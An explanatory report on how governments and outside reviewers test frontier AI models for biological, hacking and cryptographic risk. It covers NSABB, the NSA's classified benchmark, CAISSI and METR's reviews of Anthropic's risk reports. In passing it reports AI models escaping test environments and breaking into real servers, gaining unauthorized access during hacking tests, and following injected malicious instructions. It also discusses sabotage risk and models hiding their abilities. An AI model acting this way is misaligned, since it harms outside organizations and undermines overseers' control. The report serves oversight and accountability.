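The government next gave the board an assignment on AI, asking how to reduce the danger from computer models and datasets that could help someone design a pathogen. This included ways to test how well AI models could assist with specific dangerous tasks in biology and to give researchers controlled access to risky models. The board last met in November 2024, and NIH lists no report on the subject.

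By September 2026 the board had five voting members, three of whom would make a quorum, although its charter allows 25. None held a post in computer science, and the board's list of recent reports ended in 2023. The charter, filed in April 2024, was due to lapse after two years unless the government renewed it, and it is unclear whether it did. The White House did not dismiss the board's members all at once, as it did the 22 members of the National Science Board in April 2026, which Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration* reported.

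### The policy of July 2026

On 20 July 2026 the government replaced the earlier rules with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which gives the NSABB no role. The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", defined as work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat.

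Work that might fall under the ban needs review before an agency can fund it:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the proposal could meet the definition.
2. If it could, the scientist and a committee at the institution assess the risks and benefits and plan how to avoid the forbidden outcomes.
3. A single national review body examines the plan and gives the funding agency a recommendation, normally within 90 days, or within 30 in urgent cases.

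The first step is the weak point because it relies on answers from someone who wants the grant. Under the policy, a false statement can lead to a loss of federal research money for up to five years, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year.

The agencies that pay for the research set up the new panel, and its members include officials as well as outside experts, although the policy calls it an "independent third-party review body". The panel must confirm that members have no conflicts of interest and report each year on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive material. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies can share what they know with it. The panel resembles Ehrlich's commission in its access to security information and its early start, but it lacks the separation from the funding agencies that Ehrlich thought essential.

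The annual report would be an improvement if it gave reasons. GAO found in January 2026 that the health department did not always share key information about how it reviewed the risks of pathogen research.

The deadline for creating the body was 18 October, and it is not clear whether the agencies met it. Projects that NIH has flagged as possibly dangerous remain suspended until the body exists and the agencies have issued their guidance, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported concern among infectious disease specialists that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

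A finished paper with an unexpectedly dangerous result would still be a problem. Scientists must stop work and report within 24 hours if their research may have crossed the policy's threshold for dangerous research. But the policy only suggests that journals consider stricter review of such manuscripts, and it doesn't create the system the board requested in 2012 for sharing redacted details with people who need them.

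The policy is much looser on AI. Scientists may use federal money to build computer models and design new biological agents on a computer, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. The restrictions begin when a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent in a laboratory. That is a sensible place to stop a federally funded biologist, but the design itself could be harmful if someone else with a laboratory can read it.

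For AI more generally, the White House science office will convene officials from several agencies to "monitor advancements" where AI meets biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) described this group as an oversight body that would review how scientists use the technology, but the policy itself gives the group no power to approve or stop anything, no outside members and no duty to publish. The NSABB, a panel of outside scientists, had been asked how to test AI models for dangerous biological abilities but did not finish that assignment, and the new policy does not assign the question to anyone else.

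## The United States government's classified tests of AI models

The main secret AI test that the US government is known to run covers hacking, not biology. President Trump called for it on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Anthropic had recently discovered that its model Claude Mythos could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The company delayed the public release and gave an early version to about 150 key cyber defenders so they could repair the flaws first, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

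### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a testing program. The Pentagon was to act through the NSA, and Homeland Security through CISA, its cybersecurity agency. The program has four parts:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a standardized test of what a model can do in hacking, and a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model".
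2. The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others at the Pentagon.
3. A developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

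The order doesn't make clear whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models have crossed it. Most accounts assume the director does both.

Developers can't opt out of the assessment, though they can decline to hand over a model early. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a policy group, complained of a benchmark "you can't see or contest". The order attaches no penalty to the label and states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models.

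An earlier draft of the order had allowed the government 90 days with a model. Trump refused to sign it in May, hours before the planned ceremony. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases. The shorter period may make the results less reliable, because a month leaves little time for elicitation with an unfamiliar model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the length of the review among the program's possible gaps, along with narrow criteria and the chance that major developers will stay out. It also notes that the order provided no new money.

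The agencies must share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". That phrase would let the NSA show its results to a panel of outside scientists, but it doesn't require the agency to show them to anyone, even the company that built the model. The order does not provide for outside scientific review of the benchmark, the threshold or any decision about a model. Every official the director must consult works for the executive branch. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed strengthening the order.

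There are good reasons to keep such a benchmark secret. A realistic hacking test may include flaws that nobody has repaired, and the threshold could reveal what the NSA finds difficult. Developers who have seen the questions can train a model on them, on purpose or by accident, which makes the score meaningless. A developer who knew the threshold might train a model to score just below it. These reasons justify hiding the test from developers and attackers, but they don't rule out review by anyone outside the government, since a few cleared scientists could read the questions without compromising the test.

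### Pressure to volunteer

The government also has ways to control a model other than Trump's order. On 12 June, ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to suspend worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within 90 minutes. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed by a nonprofit suing for the program's records, states that the bureau relied on a power that nobody had used against an AI model before. The government first let a limited set of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, without naming them or explaining how it chose them. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

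Developers presumably remember this when deciding whether to volunteer a model. A person familiar with the discussions said the program relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

The testing may not be voluntary in practice. In December VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei did not name the models or any sources, and it is unclear what "rejected" means in a program with no licensing power. If the report is right, secret test results already influence which models people can use, so a mistake in the tests could have serious consequences.

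VandeHei called the arrangement smart and proactive, and argued that only the NSA has the skills and staff to test the best models properly. That is a strong argument for giving the NSA the job, but it also means that hardly anyone else in the government could tell whether the NSA had done it badly. The agency also wants a larger role. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

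### The framework the public can't read

The order directed the agencies to write a framework for the voluntary part of the program, and they finished it by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with selected companies, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

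People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account. The framework covers closed models, which developers do not let people download, that have state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the government must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does. Several offices share the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, rather than early versions.

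Testing a nearly finished model makes sense because an early version may behave quite differently from the one people will use, but it leaves the developer little time to fix a problem. The access logs would help investigators trace a theft, but they list who used a model without recording what they asked it. A later reviewer would also need the transcripts, and nothing public indicates whether the testers must keep them.

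The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. According to Axios, it also states that it should not be interpreted as restricting such models after their release. The most capable open models come from Chinese companies, which have no reason to volunteer. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) objected that the exclusion will be harder to defend if open models catch up with closed ones at hacking. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the 4 August meeting that they might extend the framework to open models. Outsiders can test open models most easily, so the government's secrecy covers the models that other scientists are least able to check.

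Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that some smaller developers feared secret rules, discussed with a handful of dominant firms, would favor closed models that the government had approved. A company that hasn't read the rules can't prepare for them, and may not know whether they apply to it.

### The lawsuit over the framework

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued. The group argued that Congress cannot oversee a program whose terms it hasn't seen, and that outsiders cannot tell whether the government grants early access on merit or as a favor. Independent evaluators also could not find out whether the government's review checked for the kind of behavior seen in an incident they were studying. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test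 environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of records. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, replied for all four agencies that it was withholding everything they had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the index that came with the letter:

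| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and internal or legal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal or legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

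The government's use of the national security exemption is surprising because the exemption applies only to properly classified information, and in August a White House official told Axios that the framework was not classified. The official reportedly added that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official may have been wrong, or someone may have classified at least part of the document later. The government may also be applying the exemption too broadly, which is a question for the court.

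The 28 messages in the index identify partners who could use a covered model before its release, so the government must have treated at least one model as covered. The first message dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished. The government also wrote that it drew the partners from confidential customer lists, which suggests that the companies propose their own customers and officials approve them.

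The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described the letter as a refusal to produce key documents despite the September agreement. No court ruling on the withheld records was publicly known by early December.

If Protect Democracy won its case completely, the public would learn the program's rules but would not see its tests. The group told the court that it was not asking for the classified benchmark or threshold, which the act exempts from disclosure if they are properly classified. Only people with clearances could check whether the benchmark measures what the NSA thinks it measures, and no outside scientist is publicly known to have been asked to do so.

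### The testing center that stopped publishing

The government used to do some of this work in public. The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and the Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, those agreements did not provide for public reports on the tests or cover every leading developer.

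The center published several evaluations anyway. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI for biological, hacking and programming abilities before release. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, and found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had placed in the material they were working with. Anyone could download the DeepSeek models and repeat many of the tests, which mattered because the Commerce Department had an obvious interest in making American products look good.

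In June 2026, about a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office later refused to release the framework. The instruction came amid concern that people might use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center was expected to keep testing models for other agencies.

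Some officials thought the order assigned work the center was already doing to a new group. The pause may therefore have been partly a dispute over who runs the tests. The published accounts don't show how much danger officials saw in the reports. A report can leave out hazardous tasks and still give a score and describe the method, as the center's earlier reports did.

In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. That month, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) also described lawmakers attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" approach to AI. By early December, no one had said publicly when the center might resume.

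At the end of September, Trump signed an order replacing the government's term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of an era of "super intelligence". The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

One piece of the center's work became public in October because a private partner, Scale AI, published it. Scale, which builds tests and training data for AI, had worked with the center on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. The government had chosen the subject. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models that recognized a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes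 first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Scale held back test data so that developers could not train their models on it. Readers still learned the number of questions, who had written and checked them, and how the models scored. This shows that testers can keep a dangerous-capability test useful without hiding everything about it. The comparison with the NSA's benchmark isn't perfect, because Scale's questions were deliberately ambiguous. A test built around real attacks on software would also be harder to describe safely.

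### Whether the testers should answer to the White House

In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News published the story as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center.

The center was in a weak position to object. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as the center's acting director.

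Supporters of the change think that being closer to the president could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. They have a point, because a testing center is not much use if it is ignored, and a warning about a dangerous model may have to reach someone who can act on it within days. The White House can also settle disputes among the NSA, the Treasury and Commerce over who tests what.

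Critics worry that political staff could tone down the center's findings to please the technology industry. The administration depends on that industry's cooperation and has publicly praised its growth, so it has a reason to prefer favorable findings. It could also exaggerate a danger to punish a company it dislikes. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) accused the administration of having retaliated against AI companies before.

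No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding. But the new reporting line is more worrying because the center no longer publishes its reports. When it published its results, an outside scientist could ask why a conclusion didn't match the scores. Now the staff may be the only people who know what a report contained before the White House read it.

The administration has also sought outside advice, though apparently not on the secret tests. In early October, CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that Trump had formed a new group after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Trump has separately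 asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on the risks of AI, but none was public by early December. It is unclear whether the council's members will see any classified test results. Without those results, they could say little about whether the NSA's benchmark works.

### Nuclear tests

The Energy Department began secret tests of commercial AI models about two years before the order. In April 2024 its nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, started testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet on a Top Secret system to see whether the model could reveal dangerous information about nuclear weapons. The test questions and the model's answers remain secret.

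Secrecy is easier to justify for tests of what a model can reveal about nuclear weapons than for tests of hacking. The government's authority over weapon design data doesn't depend on who produced them, so a model's correct answer may be secret even if the model derived it from public sources. Testers then can't show the transcript to company engineers who lack the right clearance. The public knows roughly how Anthropic and the NNSA built their filter for nuclear questions, but not how much the model could answer without it.

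Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention the Energy Department, and its benchmark covers only hacking. Three days after the order, Trump signed a separate memorandum directing the energy secretary and several defense and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that this work could include joint testing. Its summary of the memorandum doesn't describe any outside review of the results.

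The nuclear evaluations would probably be the easiest of the restricted ones for a cleared panel to review. The NNSA has let JASON study its most sensitive weapons data for decades, and some JASON members understand the physics well enough to tell a dangerous answer from a merely impressive one. They would still need help with elicitation, or getting models to show their full capabilities, because it requires a different skill.

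### What the British institute keeps back

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested leading models since 2023, also withholds much of its work. It announced early on that it would publish only selected results and keep details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from gaming the tests. Companies give it access voluntarily, so it also has to protect their secrets.

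One of its compromises was a December 2025 report on trends, which drew on tests of more than 30 models. The report showed how quickly the models' abilities in areas such as hacking and biology were growing, mostly without identifying the model behind each score. A government can use the trends to judge how urgently it should prepare, but they don't help a reader who wants to know whether a particular model is safe to release, and an outside scientist can't repeat a test on a model that the report doesn't name.

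The joint tests of 2024 offered a partial check on both governments, because British and American testers examined the same unreleased models and had to agree on what to publish. It is unclear whether joint testing can continue for the most important models. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner under the American framework, and the British government did not respond to Axios's questions. Companies can still choose to give the institute early access, but if they stop doing so for covered models, no other government will be able to compare its results with the NSA's before release.

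## Outside reviewers of results that AI companies withhold

The NSA has not publicly named any outside scientist who has checked its hacking benchmark. Outsiders have, however, been reading AI companies' confidential risk evidence since 2025, under contracts instead of security clearances. Much of what the public knows about these reviews comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

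In a risk report, a developer argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and sets out its evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long. Its chapter on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) rests on eight claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Anthropic can remove confidential passages from the public version, but a reviewer may be allowed to read the full text.

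METR has pointed out that commenting on a company's argument is narrower than making an independent case about the risk. A reviewer who starts from the company's claims may well find a weak one, but is less likely to notice that the company left out a claim its argument needs.

### From agreement to dissent

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its staff read both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report, which let them judge whether the redactions hid anything important. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here meant a model acting on its own in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe.

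The next review, of a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, led Anthropic to revise the report. Anthropic finished the first version on 11 February 2026 and gave METR an unredacted copy with other materials, then sent a second version on 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would improve some parts. On 12 March METR (2026) published a review of each version, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the second version.

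Anthropic argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. In May, after seeing non-public material, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the risk may still have been very low. Anthropic planned changes to the public text, and METR updated its review in anticipation of them. The updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reached the same conclusion. METR (2026) also promised a further review if Anthropic's final changes materially affected its opinion.

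These reviews of Opus 4.6 did not cover a January incident involving an early version of the model, because nobody knew about it at the time. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three other incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during hacking tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's staff had found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, they discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained the January incident, the fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as serious.

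Having to hand over evidence therefore exposed a mistake before METR had read any of the transcripts. But METR could not have weighed the January incident in its March or May reviews, because Anthropic had not noticed it. An unredacted report contains only what the company chose to write down, which is less than what is in its files. The Academies' anthrax committee had a similar problem when the FBI produced hundreds of pages after seeing the committee's finished report.

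### The terms of two later reviews

METR published two reviews of parts of the August report, one in October and one in November, which involved very different amounts of work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions.

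Even if a company never uses its veto, reviewers who know about it may choose milder words. If a company did block a review, the public might never learn that it existed. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to do the work before Anthropic announced better access for independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

For the November review, METR's staff worked for several months and saw the private report and extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it.

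In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of the Academies' secret annex on cybersecurity research got nothing comparable.

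The redactions still make the review much harder for readers to assess. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Readers can reasonably take a reviewer's word for a clear result, but when the evidence is ambiguous, they need to see how the reviewer reached a judgment. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is legitimate, since a method for speeding up AI research could help a less careful developer. But a company would also want to hide such a method from its competitors, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive mattered.

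### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The dispute in November was about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the threshold that Anthropic's safety policy sets for this. The company reaches the threshold when its models' abilities improve twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed much to the work, and automation is a plausible cause of the difference.

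In the public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

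METR was right about this. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, which is surely much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate but left out the company's doubt, and only someone who had read both versions could have noticed. In 2010 Livermore's director complained that JASON's warhead summary understated the risks in the secret report. The public had no way to check that complaint, whereas in Anthropic's case an outside reviewer could publish the number.

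METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. This matters because a company that sets its own warning threshold has an interest in finding that its models are still just short of it.

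Later events fit METR's doubts. Around the beginning of November, Anthropic wrote in its filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, concluded from the public version and Anthropic's policy that the company had already met it. The redacted report therefore gave an expert enough information to form an opinion, but she could not test that opinion against the best evidence.

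### Biological risk

METR lists no review of the August report's chapter on biological and chemical weapons, where the case for withholding details is strongest. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, Anthropic disclosed there that it had found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests. The company then took a less favorable view of the risk from existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but still rated it no higher than "low". In the same report, Anthropic changed its threshold for help with novel weapons.

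Readers can see that Anthropic changed its rating and its threshold, and can judge whether its published reasons make sense, but they can't check whether anyone got useful help during those eleven months. Checking would require access to the users' conversations and a specialist who can tell a workable protocol from a plausible but useless one.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the report. It had not done so when Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged it to request one next time. A review that the trust requested might look more independent than one that management arranged, though the trust is part of the company's structure.

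SecureBio, an outside evaluator, ran its own biological tests of GPT-5.5 in April, so readers didn't have to rely on OpenAI for the model's high scores on the knowledge tests.

Outsiders can't read the full set of questions, so they can't tell whether the answer key is correct, whether the model had seen similar questions in training, or how closely the questions match the problems that stop a would-be attacker. A reader would especially want the transcripts of the agent tasks, where the results were less clear. A second group of virologists could check the questions and answers without seeing any of OpenAI's secrets, because the questions belong to the testers.

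### Reviewers chosen by the company

In October, the law professor Evelyn Aswad asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) whether Anthropic's way of allowing independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. METR's record gives some reason for doubt, because Anthropic agreed to each review, supplied the evidence and controlled what readers could see of it. Anthropic can also decline to work with METR again.

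METR may be less vulnerable than JASON was to losing a sponsor, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. But it still depends on developers for access to their private files, so a developer could put pressure on it by withholding that access.

An even bigger worry is that companies may not act on what they learn. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that governments, universities and independent groups published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 179 findings that met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. They documented some use in government policy for 40 of 211 adverse findings,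 and only one case involved binding action.

These figures probably overstate how often companies ignore a warning. A developer may fix a problem quietly, or may already have been working on it when the report came out. But if the fix isn't disclosed, outsiders can't tell whether the danger remains. METR's work with OpenAI shows that a better record is possible. In October 2025 METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, along with details of OpenAI's response.

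*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper, compares these reviews with audits in older industries and argues that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard elsewhere. It accepts that many details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them, so publishing more would not be enough. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited time to continuous checking designed to work even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. METR's reviews look closer to the bottom of that scale. METR itself said that nobody should consider its early work on GPT-4 and Claude an audit.

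The companies have a reasonable case for moving gradually. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that few organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that without technical standards their results are hard to compare. Sharing secrets also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

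Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that legislation is essential but slow and that companies can act sooner by governing themselves. Members of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, answered in Tech Policy Press that Anthropic could do more. They are obviously attached to their own model of oversight, but their criticism is consistent with Amodei's statement that the industry should look for mechanisms that go further.

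METR's best answer to its critics is that it published unwelcome conclusions about a company it depends on for access, in May and again in November. As with JASON, though, outsiders see only published reviews, so they can't tell how a company would treat a much more damaging one.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

METR could at least tell readers what kind of evidence it had seen. The public knows far less about the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in their joint statement of 5 December. The companies did not name any of the affected algorithms, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) noted.

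Anthropic and OpenAI described the weaknesses in general terms, saying that they lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies are moving their systems to the new encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Such a move is expensive and disruptive, so it is some evidence that they take the findings seriously.

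The government's description was harder to interpret. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the NSA's phrase "significant threat" with the calmer statement that the agency had joined the same day. They could both be true, because an enemy can record encrypted messages now and read them years later. A weakness that nobody can yet exploit may therefore already endanger information that must stay secret for years. But outsiders can only guess whether this explanation is right, because they don't know how far the attacks have progressed.

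Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times account, based on people familiar with the matter, that the NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. As of 4 December, neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request. VandeHei reported that Google had also told the government of faster progress than expected, though to a lesser extent, and that it was unclear whether every company had paused. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

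Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the 2012 Turing Award, had argued against slowing such research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), published the day before the joint statement. She supported careful disclosure, especially when defenders need time to repair a system. But she argued that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies, and that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open research, peer review and attempts to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the article declares this interest.

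The NSA's reported fear and Goldwasser's argument depend on different guesses about how close others are to the same results. A pause prevents foreign laboratories from stealing a discovery they could not make themselves if they are years behind, but mostly delays the defenders if those laboratories are close. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which favors Goldwasser's view, although both are American and among the most advanced. The companies cited Goldwasser in their statement and announced no pause.

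Goldwasser's case for research also relies on open scrutiny, which the restricted findings have not had. Outsiders could examine other cryptographic work that Anthropic published in 2026. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that did not threaten any system in use, and on 30 November the company released papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum encryption.

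| Finding | What the public has | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures | The published attack | Anyone with the code, by seeing whether it recovers keys from a weaker version of the scheme |
| A faster attack on AES, a widely used cipher, with some of its rounds removed | The published attack | Specialists, perhaps with a machine-checked proof, though they must confirm that it proves the right statement |
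| A quantum attack on certain lattice schemes, which would need astronomical resources | Research papers | Specialists in lattices and quantum computing |
| The weaknesses disclosed in December | A general description | The companies, and government officials to the extent that the companies shared the details |

Anthropic and OpenAI named no outside cryptographer who had checked the restricted findings, and VandeHei's account mentions none. Goldwasser's article does not indicate that she had seen the findings. She based her reassurance on "the evidence available today" and cited the authorities' assessment of the threat. The NSA is well qualified to check the mathematics, but it also breaks codes, so some people will not trust it to tell them how worried they should be. In the SKIPJACK review, the public at least knew the names of five outsiders who had seen the secret cipher.

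The companies might be able to demonstrate an attack without publishing it. An outside cryptographer could generate a key too strong for known methods but weaker than those in everyday use, and ask the companies to break it. Breaking it would be convincing evidence that they had found a new method. It would also reveal which kind of encryption was vulnerable, and perhaps roughly how vulnerable. The companies may have decided that even this was too much for an attacker to know.

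## What a cleared panel would check in a restricted AI evaluation

An AI company could prove that it had a working cryptographic attack by breaking a key that an outside cryptographer had generated. But testers of dangerous capabilities more often want to show that a model can't do something, which no single demonstration can prove. A capable model can score low because of weak elicitation, badly chosen tasks or a bug in the grading software.

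Suppose an agency has 300 secret hacking tasks and treats a model as dangerous if it can solve 65% of tasks of that kind. A new model solves 180 of the 300, or 60%. The agency declares the model below the threshold and asks a cleared panel whether that conclusion is sound.

### Whether the tasks stand for the real threat

The panel would start with the agency's threat model, which describes the attacker and where that attacker would get stuck without help. It would also need all 300 tasks and a list of those the testers considered and dropped. Specialists could then catch a test that measures the wrong skill. For example, if the feared attacker needs help staying hidden inside a network for weeks, 300 puzzles about breaking in won't measure whether the AI can provide that help, however precise the score.

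Outsiders have rarely had a say at this stage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that an internal group at OpenAI approved the company's threat models and that no third party validated them.

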